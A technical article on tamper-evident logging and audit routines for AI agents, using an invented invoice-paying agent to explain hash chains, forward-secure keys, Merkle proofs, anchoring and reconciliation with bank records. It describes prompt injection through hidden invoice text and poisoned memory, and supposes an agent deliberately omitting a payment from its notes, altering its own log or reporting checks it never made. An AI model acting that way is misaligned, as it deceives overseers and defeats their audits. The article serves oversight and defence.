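# Tamper-resistant logs and self-audits as a check on an AI agent's memory of its own actions

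## How an agent remembers its actions, and how the record goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell, an email service or a payment system. A task may take hours or span many sessions. The model itself keeps no memory between calls to it, so its only record of its earlier actions is text that other software stores and includes in its input. That text can have gaps and mistakes, and several parties, including the agent, may be able to change it.

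One remedy is a self-auditing timeline, a time-ordered log of the agent's actions with a routine that regularly checks the log and the agent's memory for discrepancies. The log is tamper-evident if a reader can detect later changes to it, and tamper-resistant if changes are hard to make, for example because the storage does not allow overwriting.

The model for such a record is the aircraft flight recorder, a protected device that stores instrument readings and cockpit sound so that investigators need not rely on anyone's memory of an accident. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed activity logs for AI agents, which they defined as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent. They wanted both the deployer (the company that runs the agent) and the provider of each tool to keep one. Because harm can surface after an agent has stopped running, logs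 may have to outlast the agent, and investigators may have to combine the logs of agents that continued one another's work. They also noted that logs can threaten privacy, because when agents act for people in most things, an agent's log records most of what the person does.

Developers began protecting these logs against alteration later. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works, and the descriptions of the logging systems it compared don't mention signatures or tamper evidence. The survey is incomplete because it found its sample by following citations from fifteen starting works. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that at least two systems from 2026 protect their logs, including one called Agent Flight Recorder.

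### One tool call, from request to trace

A model on its own only produces text. The software that runs it, called the harness, sends the model its input, executes its tool calls and usually writes the record of the run. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model emits a structured request and the application's code carries it out.

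Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one call through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user has asked for a diagram in a project's README file:

1. The harness sends the model a list of items: instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the local machine and the user's request.
2. The model replies with a request to run a shell command that prints the README. The request carries an identifier.
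3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness appends the request and the command's output to the list, both under the same identifier, and sends the longer list back to the model.

The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. While the loop runs, the harness can save what passes through it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A trace is the stored record of one run, with its messages, tool calls and outputs in order.

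The model's only evidence that an action worked is the text returned in the fourth step. If a payment tool returns "done" and the bank later rejects the transfer, both the context and the trace still contain "done". Some tools also run where the application can't observe them, so the local trace of those calls is a copy of the provider's report. For example, Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers and sends the application a report of what ran and what came back.

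### Four places that hold the past

After a few hours of this loop, the evidence of the agent's actions is in its context, its persistent memory, the harness's log and the effects of those actions on the world.

The context is the text that the model receives on a given call. The harness assembles it, so whoever controls the harness can change it. The context has a maximum length, and as a run approaches that limit, the harness compacts the context by replacing it with a shorter summary so the agent can keep working. The model itself usually writes the summary, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, and most harnesses trigger compaction at 90–95% of the limit. Users cannot always read the whole result. For example, Bolin reports that the compacted context in Codex now includes an encrypted item.

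Persistent memory consists of notes or files that an agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model issue commands to create, edit, rename and delete these files, while the application runs the commands and stores the results. The model also receives a warning that it may lose its context at any moment. For software projects, the guide recommends a progress log that the agent reads at the start of each session and updates at the end. The agent therefore writes, edits and reads the same notes. The application's owner and any outsider who gains access to the stored files can also change them.

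The harness writes its own log, but who can change it depends on where the file is stored. Claude Code's traces are plain text, and Anthropic states that the operating system's file permissions are their only protection. The program deletes most of them after 30 days by default, and users can delete them sooner or stop the program from writing them at all. These options are useful because any password that a command prints ends up in the file. But Claude Code can also run any command that its user could run, so unless a sandbox or a permission rule prevents it, the agent can access the file that records its own actions. Shah and Kathrotia therefore require the audit log to be kept in a separate store that the agent cannot modify.

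Other parties record an agent's effects in the world, for example in a bank's ledger or a mail server's log. The agent can cause an entry in the ledger but cannot edit it. These independent records are limited in scope, since a tool provider generally sees only the requests that reach its own service, as Chan and colleagues point out, while the deployer can see all of the agent's outputs. Effects on the agent's own machine are weaker evidence, because an agent that can write a file can usually rewrite it.

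### Example: a morning of payments

Consider an invented agent that pays invoices for a small firm. The harness's log and the bank's ledger for one morning look like this:

| Time | Harness's log | Bank's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Reads an invoice | |
| 09:02 | Pays supplier A €4,200 | €4,200 paid |
| 09:05 | Payment to supplier B refused, over the limit | |
| 09:06 | Asks a person for approval | |
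| 09:08 | *no entry* | €1,500 paid |
| 09:10 | Pays supplier B €9,800 | €9,800 paid |
| 09:12 | Emails a summary | |

The harness then compacts the context, leaving only "paid A and B, no problems" in the agent's memory. Payments total €14,000 in the log and €15,500 in the ledger. The memory is right about A and B, but it no longer includes the refusal or the request for approval, and it doesn't mention the €1,500.

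The log also lacks an answer to the 09:06 request for approval, so a reader cannot tell from it whether anyone authorised the payment at 09:10. Real traces often have this defect. Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing agent traces through an automatic monitor, and Shah and Kathrotia report that these traces rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

### How a record goes wrong

*An action never enters the log.* The €1,500 might come from a script that the agent started and that kept running on its own, from a person using the same account, or from a retry. Retries are a known hazard because an agent that resumes after a crash or delegates part of its work can execute a single approval several times. An attacker can also keep actions out of the log by steering the agent onto a channel that the harness does not record or by flooding the log with events. Shah and Kathrotia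 list both attacks as unsolved in their own design.

*Compaction loses details.* *KVMem* (2026) defines *H* as the full history and *C(H)* as its compacted form. Because compaction discards information, two different histories *H₁* and *H₂* can have the same compacted form, *C(H₁)* = *C(H₂)*. A morning on which the payment to B went through at once would also compact to "paid A and B, no problems", so an agent could not work out from that summary alone which morning it was.

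The losses are also uneven. On a set of long programming tasks, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary dropped about one in three of the rules against cheating but kept the goal and the agent's progress. Their explanation is that the agent can re-read its files, but a rule that exists only in the context is lost when the context is discarded. They studied instructions rather than past actions, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to a refusal, since a refused payment may leave no trace outside the log, while a completed one changes a balance that the agent can look up.

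The full history may well survive in storage, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) observes that the agent then acts only on the compacted version. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) adds that a summary is a new text in another voice, which can make an open matter look settled, and that an agent with no information about what was removed has little reason to look for it. The coding agent Pi therefore opens each compacted context with a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. The notice helps only if the agent would think to check the parts of the summary that are wrong. *SemaClaw* (2026) warns that if a summary drops a constraint or misstates the result of a finished subtask, later steps build on the error without correcting it.

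*A note is false or out of date.* An agent may mark a feature as finished in its progress log when it has written the code but not tested it. Anthropic's guide therefore advises marking a feature complete only after an end-to-end check. Other notes are true when written but become outdated. Notes can also lose their qualifications when the harness merges old entries, which Shah and Kathrotia discuss as "authority collapse". In the payments example, "a person approved this one invoice from B" might become "payments to B may exceed the limit".

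*The agent invents an action.* In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) use "agent hallucinations" for fictitious or erroneous operations that arise inside the agent's own processes, including its handling of memory. For example, the 09:12 email might state that the agent had confirmed the bank details with both suppliers, when the trace shows no tool call for doing so. Wang and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between links in a record that the harness emits as things happen, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent only declares. They rate declared links as the weakest.

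*Someone edits or deletes an entry.* A person or program with access to the log could remove the refusal at 09:05. A harness also routinely deletes the steps it abandons when it rolls a run back to an earlier state, but the payments made in those steps still stand. The deleted text can still affect the model's decisions, because inference servers keep intermediate results of its computation to save time. In 25 of 63 cases that Shah and Kathrotia cite, leftovers from an aborted branch changed a decision although the text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored state fixed the problem in every case.

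*Two readers receive two versions.* The keeper of the log could give the firm's owner a copy with the 09:05 refusal and the auditor a copy without it. Each copy is internally consistent, so neither reader has reason to be suspicious until they compare copies. This is called a fork, and some forks are innocent. For example, Claude Code lets a user copy a session's history into a new session and continue from there, which leaves two records that share a beginning and then diverge.

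### Error, attack and concealment

The same defective record can have different causes. "Paid A and B, no problems" could be an honest error, since compaction routinely drops details without anyone intending it. But the invoice at 09:00 might also have contained hidden text instructing the agent to pay a further €1,500 and report nothing unusual, which is an outside attack called prompt injection. The effects of such an attack can last. In one experiment that Shah and Kathrotia describe, a web agent read a single manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and recalled them later on other websites. Finally, the agent might have made the payment and deliberately left it out of its notes, or altered the log, so that a person would not find out.

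An auditor cannot tell from the wording of a false memory whether it came from an honest error, an attacker, or an agent concealing its actions. Spot checks will find some honest errors, because those occur regardless of where the auditor looks. But an attacker or a concealing agent can target records the auditor does not inspect.

The design of a log depends more on which adversary it has to withstand. Shah and Kathrotia assume an adversary who controls what the agent reads but cannot touch the harness or its store, and they exclude an operator who rewrites the log. *Hearsay* (2026) treats the harness as the adversary, free to omit, invent or alter entries during the run or afterwards. A design that is sound against the first adversary may be useless against the second. If the firm's own software made the €1,500 payment and didn't log it, denying the agent access to the log would not have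 helped.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were written. It is complete if it includes every action it should. The payments log may have integrity, with all six lines exactly as the harness wrote them, but it is still incomplete.

Checking integrity and checking completeness require different evidence. If someone deletes the 09:05 line after the harness has written it, the log loses both integrity and completeness, and cryptographic methods such as hash chains can expose the deletion. If the harness never wrote a line for 09:08, no earlier version of the log contains one either, so every integrity check passes. To find that gap, someone has to compare the log with a record from another party that saw the action, here the bank.

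Whether a log is complete also depends on the rule for what it should record. Chan and colleagues allowed for logs that record only actions above a significance threshold, to save storage and protect privacy. If the rule covered only payments of €2,000 or more, the log above would be complete even though the €1,500 is missing.

Neither property guarantees that an entry is true. If a tool returns a false confirmation, the log can contain an unaltered line reading "payment done" when the bank has no such payment. Similarly, a faithful record of the agent's own statements proves that the agent made them, not that they were correct, as *Hearsay* notes about its proposed log.

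## What cryptography can prove about a log

Cryptography can show that a log has not been altered, but not that it is complete or that its entries are true. The basic technique is to compute a short fingerprint of the log and give that fingerprint to someone else. That person can later recompute the fingerprint from the log and compare it with their copy. If they match, nobody has changed the entries since the first fingerprint was made.

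### Hash functions and chains

The fingerprint comes from a hash function *H*, which turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, always returns 32 bytes, whether the input is one line or a year of traces. The same input always gives the same output, and even a small change to the input gives an unrelated output.

Logs depend on collision resistance, which Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, a design for authorising robots' actions, define as the computational infeasibility of finding two different inputs *x* and *x′* with *H(x)* = *H(x′)*. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but finding one for SHA-256 by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Collision resistance has to hold even against the log's own writer, who could otherwise prepare two versions of an entry with the same fingerprint,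 log one and produce the other in a dispute.

Hash functions work on bytes, so the software must always encode the same entry as the same bytes. If the harness writes an amount as "4200" and the checking program re-encodes it as "4200.0", the hashes differ and the check raises a false alarm. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore encodes entries in a deterministic binary format instead of JSON, a common text format that doesn't fix the order of fields or the way decimal numbers are written.

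A hash chain links the entries of a log by including each fingerprint in the input to the next:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the *i*th entry, ‖ means joining two strings of bytes, and *h₀* is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The payments log has six entries, so the harness computes six fingerprints:

| *i* | Entry *eᵢ* | Fingerprint stored beside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Reads an invoice | *h₁* = *H*(*h₀* ‖ *e₁*) |
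| 2 | 09:02 Pays supplier A €4,200 | *h₂* = *H*(*h₁* ‖ *e₂*) |
| 3 | 09:05 Payment to supplier B refused, over the limit | *h₃* = *H*(*h₂* ‖ *e₃*) |
| 4 | 09:06 Asks a person for approval | *h₄* = *H*(*h₃* ‖ *e₄*) |
| 5 | 09:10 Pays supplier B €9,800 | *h₅* = *H*(*h₄* ‖ *e₅*) |
| 6 | 09:12 Emails a summary | *h₆* = *H*(*h₅* ‖ *e₆*) |

To check the log, a program starts from *h₀*, recomputes every fingerprint and compares it with the stored one.

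If someone edits entry 3 to read "Payment to supplier B delayed", the program computes *H*(*h₂* ‖ *e₃′*), gets a value other than *h₃* and reports a mismatch at 09:05. Replacing the stored *h₃* with the new value only moves the mismatch to entry 4, because the harness computed *h₄* from the old *h₃*.

Deleting entry 3 also fails the check. Entry 4 now follows entry 2, and *H*(*h₂* ‖ *e₄*) does not equal the stored *h₄*.

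The check doesn't detect the removal of the last entry, because nothing in the first five entries depends on the sixth. The shortened log looks exactly like one from a harness that stopped at 09:10.

An intruder who edits entry 3 can also pass the check by calculating new values *h₃′* to *h₆′* and storing them over the old ones. This takes a fraction of a second and requires no secret, since *H* is public. In *AIAUTHZ*, Kodathala (2026) acknowledges this limit for the hash-chained log of a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls. Someone with the privileges to rewrite the entire database escapes detection unless an outside party holds the latest fingerprint.

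Now suppose the harness had emailed *h₆* to the firm's accountant at 09:13. The shortened log ends in *h₅* and the recomputed log ends in *h₆′*, so neither matches the accountant's copy. One 32-byte value protects all six entries because each fingerprint depends on everything before it.

Some designs store only the previous entry's hash with each entry. No stored hash covers the last entry, so an edit to it passes verification, as Bindschaedler and colleagues found when they tampered with such a chain.

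### Signatures and forward integrity

Anyone can recompute a plain hash chain, so many designs add a secret key. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short code that only a holder of the key can compute or check. A digital signature is made with the writer's private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. If the harness signs *h₆*, someone who can edit the file but doesn't have the private key cannot produce a valid signature for *h₆′*.

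The weakness is that the key has to be on the machine that writes the log. An intruder who takes over the machine finds the key there and can sign a rewritten history. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, addressed this by changing the key after every entry. Applied to the payments log, the core of their scheme works as follows:

1. The harness and a separate trusted machine agree on a secret starting key *A₁*.
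2. For each entry, the harness computes the fingerprint *hᵢ* and a MAC of it under the current key *Aᵢ*.
3. The harness computes the next key, *Aᵢ₊₁* = *H*(*Aᵢ*), and irretrievably erases *Aᵢ*.

An intruder who takes over the machine at 09:11, after the fifth entry, finds only *A₆*. To rewrite the 09:05 refusal, the intruder would need *A₃*, and computing *A₃* from *A₆* would require inverting the hash function. The trusted machine still has *A₁*, so it can derive every later key and check every code. This property, called forward integrity, prevents an intruder from forging entries from before the break-in.

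The intruder can still delete entries. To expose this, Schneier and Kelsey have the machine register each log with the trusted machine when the log starts and write a closing entry when it ends. An intruder who cuts the log back to 09:02 cannot then add a valid closing entry at that point, because the key for it no longer exists. A missing closing entry is suspicious, although a crash would also leave the log without one.

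Anyone able to check a MAC could also have forged it, so a supplier who disagrees with the firm would have to trust the machine that holds *A₁*. Kelsey credited Jason Holt with extending the idea to digital signatures, which anyone can verify. Travis H. reproduced Kelsey's message on a cryptography mailing list (*Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006).

### The limit at the moment of takeover

These methods don't protect entries written after an intruder takes over the machine. Schneier and Kelsey point out that the intruder can then make it log anything, with valid codes. The journal version of their paper, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), also limits its guarantee to entries made before the compromise.

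Cryptography can detect the deletion of log entries but can't prevent it. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

For an AI agent, the limit depends on who controls the harness. If hidden text in an invoice misleads the model but the harness is intact, the harness still records the resulting payment correctly. But if the agent can run commands with the harness's permissions, it may be able to read the current key, and then an auditor can't rely on later entries. An operator who is dishonest from the start can keep copies of keys that the scheme requires them to erase. Kelsey made the same reservation in the mailing-list message, writing that these logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

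Schneier and Kelsey considered their scheme worthwhile only where a machine cannot continuously send its log entries to a trusted one. Most agents are better connected than the devices Schneier and Kelsey had in mind, such as smart cards and digital cameras. A harness that calls a model over the network at every step can usually send each entry to another machine immediately. Forward integrity then protects the entries that have not yet arrived.

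### Merkle trees and short proofs

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) makes the harsher assumption that the logger, the log's only author, can never be trusted. The logger must publish a signed fingerprint of the log after each new entry. Auditors, at least one of whom is assumed to be honest, keep these fingerprints and demand proof that the log still matches them.

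Proving that an entry belongs to a hash chain with a given final fingerprint takes a lot of data, because the logger has to hand over every later entry. In a log of 1,000,000 entries, that means about 500,000 entries on average, or 16 megabytes even if each is only 32 bytes.

A Merkle tree is more economical because it combines hashes in pairs. For the payments log, let *Lᵢ* be the hash of entry *i*. The harness then computes:

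- *a* = *H*(*L₁* ‖ *L₂*), *b* = *H*(*L₃* ‖ *L₄*) and *c* = *H*(*L₅* ‖ *L₆*)
- *d* = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*)
- *R* = *H*(*d* ‖ *c*)

The last value, *R*, is the root, which serves as the fingerprint of the whole log. In practice, the software puts a 0 before each entry and a 1 before each pair when it hashes them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the firm has to prove to supplier B that the refusal at 09:05 is on record, and the supplier already holds *R*. The firm sends entry 3 together with *L₄*, *a* and *c*. The supplier hashes the entry to get *L₃*, combines it with *L₄* to get *b*, combines *a* with *b* to get *d*, and combines *d* with *c*. If the result is *R*, the refusal is in the log. The supplier does not need to read the other five entries to check this.

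A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains the earlier version unchanged. After the request for approval at 09:06, the log had four entries and its root was *d*. Suppose an auditor kept *d*. When the log reaches six entries, the firm sends *R* and *c*, and the auditor checks that *H*(*d* ‖ *c*) = *R*. If someone had since removed the refusal, the first four positions would no longer hash to *d*, and the firm could not find a *c* that passes. The proof is this short because four is a power of two; other lengths take a few more hashes.

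Each extra hash in an inclusion proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Since 2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of 1,000,000 entries needs 20 levels. An inclusion proof therefore takes at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach's upper bound for a consistency proof is twice the number of levels, which here is 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

These proofs are widely used in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates identifying websites. When someone submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to include it within a set time. If the certificate is missing after that time, the submitter has evidence against the operator. A tool provider could demand a similar signed promise from a harness.

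An inclusion proof can show that the log contains the refusal, but someone ordinarily has to read the whole log to confirm that it contains no second payment to supplier B. Google's description of such logs assumes that a few dedicated auditors will download everything, while ordinary users check only the short proofs.

Crosby and Wallach reduce this work by storing a summary at each node of the tree and including it in the hash. If the summary is the largest payment below the node, an auditor can ask for all payments above €5,000. The summary at *d* is €4,200, so the auditor can skip the first four entries and open only the last two, which include the €9,800 payment. The same method lets a firm delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would help with traces that contain passwords or personal data. But no query would find the €1,500 payment, because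 it never entered the log.

### Anchors, witnesses and forks

All of these proofs compare the log with a fingerprint that the reader already has. If the operator supplies the log and the fingerprint at the same time, it can rewrite both. To prevent this, the operator can deposit fingerprints at intervals with a party it does not control, like the accountant who received *h₆*. A fingerprint deposited this way is called an anchor. A party that keeps anchors and checks that each is consistent with the previous one is called a witness.

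Anchors also expose forks, such as the one where the auditor's copy lacks the 09:05 refusal and the owner's copy has all six entries. The firm can give both copies a correct chain and a valid signature, but only the owner's copy can match an anchor of *R* from 09:13.

The two readers can also discover the fork without an anchor by comparing roots. They ask the firm for a consistency proof between the auditor's five-entry root and the other reader's six-entry root, which the firm cannot produce. If both copies had been the same length, two different signed roots would be enough to prove that the firm had signed two histories. Crosby and Wallach therefore require anyone who adds an entry to send the resulting fingerprint to auditors immediately, and require the auditors to exchange the fingerprints they receive.

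Operators can also witness one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe an extension in which two machines exchange the current fingerprints of their chains, and each records the other's in its own log. Anyone who then rewrites one log must also rewrite the other to avoid detection. Two companies whose agents trade with each other could do this at every transaction, using a few dozen bytes each time.

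Entries written since the last anchor have no outside protection. If the firm anchors its log on the hour, all six payments entries are exposed until 10:00. An intruder at 09:30 who defeats the local seals can remove the refusal and recompute the chain, and the harness will then anchor the falsified version. The window of exposure equals the number of entries per anchor multiplied by the average time between entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that, at one entry per second, anchoring every 100 entries leaves a window of 100 seconds, and anchoring every 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes.

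An operator can also widen the window deliberately by delaying an anchor until it knows whether the latest entries are embarrassing, so someone has to notice when an anchor is late. An anchor also preserves only the log's fingerprint. If the operator loses the log, or claims to have lost it, the witness can prove that a log existed but can't read it.

Someone must also carry out the checks. Crosby and Wallach argue that if the logger knows that nobody will audit a given fingerprint, it can alter the entries that fingerprint covers without risk. They allow auditors to check a random sample, since a logger that tampers regularly will eventually be caught. If auditors check one fingerprint in ten, a logger that tampers on 20 separate occasions has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of escaping detection, but one that tampers once has a 90% chance. A firm that wants to hide a single refused payment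 needs to tamper only once, so for consequential actions an auditor should check every fingerprint.

### Whom the reader has to trust

Four common ways of fixing a fingerprint differ mainly in whom the reader must trust. The simplest is the operator's own signature, but until someone else receives a copy, the operator can change the log and sign a new fingerprint without being detected. A timestamping authority signs the fingerprint together with the time it was received. A transparency log enters the fingerprint in a public Merkle tree. A public blockchain records it in a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The table builds on a comparison by Bindschaedler and colleagues.

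| Method | The reader trusts | The parties must agree in advance on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's signature | The operator, and anyone with access to its private key | The operator's public key | The operator signs a rewritten log |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and key | The authority | The authority signs a false time |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, with witnesses as a check | The log | Readers receive different trees and never compare them |
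| Public blockchain | The chain's continued availability and the permanence of its history | Which account belongs to the operator | The operator uses a second account, or the chain is unavailable |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only the blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without first choosing an intermediary. This is true of storing the fingerprint, but the parties still need a reliable way to learn which account is the operator's. The researchers suggest a signed notice. An operator with two undisclosed accounts could anchor two histories and later reveal the convenient one. The researchers' prototype did not include the alternatives, so they compared the approaches only by design.

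For a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. For two parties that already accept a common auditor, they expect a timestamping authority or a transparency log to be cheaper. Crosby and Wallach mention an older option, publishing the fingerprint in a newspaper. For the small firm in the example, automatically emailing the fingerprint to the accountant every few minutes would give most of the benefit, as long as the agent can't access the accountant's mailbox.

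### Signatures on logs kept for years

Organisations may keep an agent's log for years, and signature schemes weaken over time. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that AI agents had reduced the cost of forging signatures made with old 1024-bit keys for RSA, a long-established signature scheme. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure.

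On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. By the next day, neither the companies nor the US government had disclosed whether the flaws weaken the algorithms or break them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*).

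Later news suggests a weakness in elliptic curve cryptography, a family of methods behind many digital signatures. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a New York Times report about it on 8 December. *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Slashdot, 2026) summarised the same report more narrowly, as a flaw in one version that an attacker could exploit without a quantum computer.

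If the report is right, the finding could matter for agent logs. Chepuri and Srivastava list Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme, as a practical choice for signatures, and Agent Flight Recorder signs its blockchain transactions with ECDSA, another elliptic-curve scheme. It is unclear from the companies' statement whether either scheme is affected.

A forger who can break a signature scheme in 2031 can write a false log, date it 2026 and sign it with the operator's key. The false log and the genuine one would then both have valid signatures, and a court could not tell from the signatures alone which is real. This applies to every log signed under the broken scheme, including those signed long before anyone knew of the weakness.

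An anchor from 2026 would still distinguish them. The forger would need a collision in the hash function to match a fingerprint that a witness has held since then, and hash functions such as SHA-256 do not use elliptic curves. The witness must have kept the fingerprint itself, because a timestamp is also a signature, and a forger who breaks the authority's signature scheme can backdate it. On a blockchain, a forger could submit new anchors in the operator's name, but Agent Flight Recorder counts only the earliest anchor for each batch, so anchors already on the chain would remain valid as long as the chain's own history is intact.

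An operator can protect old logs by resealing them. It signs the fingerprint of the old log together with its original signatures under a post-quantum scheme such as ML-DSA, then deposits the result with a witness. The new seal proves only that the log existed on the day of resealing, so the operator has to reseal it before forgery under the old scheme becomes practical. On 2 December, the US NSA (2026) advised owners of national security systems to list the digital signatures they depend on and make sure their systems can change algorithms.

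The new scheme may also need replacing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, before any production system depended on it. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on ML-DSA, though Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it poses no immediate threat. A log format for long retention therefore needs a field for the signature algorithm and room to add later seals beside the first.

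## How an audit routine compares memory, log and outside effects

The payments log passes every cryptographic check and still lacks a payment, so someone has to compare it with records kept elsewhere. An audit routine is a program that does this at set times and reports what doesn't match. It works as follows:

1. Fix the period to audit, and save a copy of the agent's memory as it stands at the end of that period.
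2. Recompute the log's hash chain and compare the result with the last anchor.
3. Match log entries with outside records by identifier, in both directions. For each logged payment, look for a payment at the bank, and for each payment at the bank, look for a log entry.
4. Split the agent's memory into separate claims and compare each one with the log. Then list the refusals, errors and approval requests in the log that the memory lacks.
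5. Classify each discrepancy by the records that disagree and the possible causes.
6. Report the discrepancies to someone other than the agent.
7. Append a correction to the log, and leave the faulty entry as it is.

The audit needs to allow for delayed records near the end of the period it covers. If the bank doesn't book a 09:10 payment until the next day, an audit at 10:00 the same morning will wrongly report it as missing. Accountants handle this by carrying unmatched items forward and raising an alarm only if the items are still unmatched after a fixed delay.

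Matching by amount and time is unreliable, because two payments of €4,200 to supplier A could be two invoices or one invoice paid twice. The harness should therefore generate a reference for each payment and send it to the bank with the payment. It must not take the reference from text in a tool's output, which an attacker may have written. Shah and Kathrotia report that, in the replay by Kekatos and colleagues, one planted line defeated a simple check of where content came from in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that the harness had issued fixed this.

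The correction goes at the end of the log because editing the original entry would break the chain and destroy the evidence of the error. When an organisation must erase personal data from an old entry, Kodathala's gateway clears the entry's encrypted contents but leaves its row in place, so the chain stays unbroken.

### The payments example

Suppose the routine runs at 10:00 and covers 09:00 to 09:15. The accountant has held the fingerprint *h₆* since 09:13, and the log still matches it, so nobody has changed the six entries since then.

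Both logged payments appear in the bank's records, but the bank also has a €1,500 payment at 09:08 with no log entry. A routine that only looked up logged payments at the bank would have found no discrepancies that morning. Comparing the totals would have caught the €1,500, but it misses errors that cancel out, such as overpaying A and underpaying B by the same amount.

The memory "paid A and B, no problems" contains three claims. The log and the bank both support the two payments, but the refusal at 09:05 contradicts "no problems". The memory also omits the 09:06 request for approval, and the log has no answer to that request.

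| Finding | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank has a €1,500 payment that the log lacks | Money left the account, and the log is incomplete | Who started the payment and whether anyone authorised it | The credentials the bank received with the payment |
| The memory lacks the 09:05 refusal | The agent's current account of the morning is wrong | Whether compaction dropped the refusal or the agent left it out deliberately | The full context from before compaction |
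| The log has no answer to the 09:06 request | The log contains no evidence of approval for the 09:10 payment | Whether a person approved it by another route | The approver's own messages |

The bank's ledger is strong evidence that the €1,500 payment was made, but weak evidence about whether the agent was involved. If the payment was made with an employee's personal login, the agent probably wasn't involved. If it was made with the harness's credentials, the agent or the harness probably caused it.

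The 09:12 email helps show when the refusal was lost, because the agent sent it before the harness compacted the context. If the email mentions the refusal, compaction probably dropped it. If the email instead reads "no problems", the omission predates the summary. Even then, the agent may simply have judged the refusal unimportant once the payment had gone through.

The routine then appends a seventh entry, dated 10:00, stating that the bank's ledger has a €1,500 payment at 09:08 that is missing from the log. It should not insert a line dated 09:08, because the harness recorded nothing at that time. The agent's memory also needs to be corrected, or the agent will keep working as if the morning had gone smoothly.

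A clean result would have been only limited evidence that the agent's memory was accurate. The bank can confirm payments and the mail server can confirm the email, but there may be no outside record of the agent reading an invoice. For actions without an outside record, the routine can check only that the log is unaltered and that the memory agrees with it.

### What the harness has to record

The routine can only compare what someone has recorded. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write an entry at every "state transfer", meaning every point where information moves between the context, the stored history, persistent memory and the outside world. They list eight:

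| Transfer | What the harness records |
|---|---|
| Observation: a tool's output enters the context | Source, trust level, hash of the content, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly: the harness loads rules, tool definitions and memories | Hashes of what it loaded, and which memories it admitted |
| Compaction: a summary replaces older text | Which identifiers and user constraints survived, with a pointer to the full transcript and its hash |
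| Memory write: the agent saves a note | The writer, the sources of the note, and the result of any check on it |
| Consolidation: the harness merges old notes | The source notes, their authority, and which notes the merger replaced |
| Action: the agent changes something outside | Tool, arguments, time, inputs behind the decision, the approval used, and how often that approval has already served |
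| Rollback: the harness restores an earlier state | The restored snapshots, and the outside effects that remain |
| Delegation: the agent passes a task to another agent | The task, the permissions passed on, and the result |

In the payments example, the compaction entry would let an auditor find the lost refusal. The entry points to the full transcript, which still contains the 09:05 line, and the auditor can check that transcript against the hash. This works only while the transcript exists, so Shah and Kathrotia require the harness to keep any history that fed into persistent memory for as long as that memory lasts. The harness also needs to archive screenshots, because it can't go back and capture an earlier state of a web page.

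Constraints need special care because compaction can lose them. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, it kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the harness extract the constraints from the user's messages before any outside text enters the context, and check after each compaction that they are all still there. An ordinary program can check that invoice numbers have survived, but recognising a reworded constraint takes a model, which adds cost and can be misled by hidden text. The harness could treat refusals and open requests for approval the same way, and copy them word for word beside the summary.

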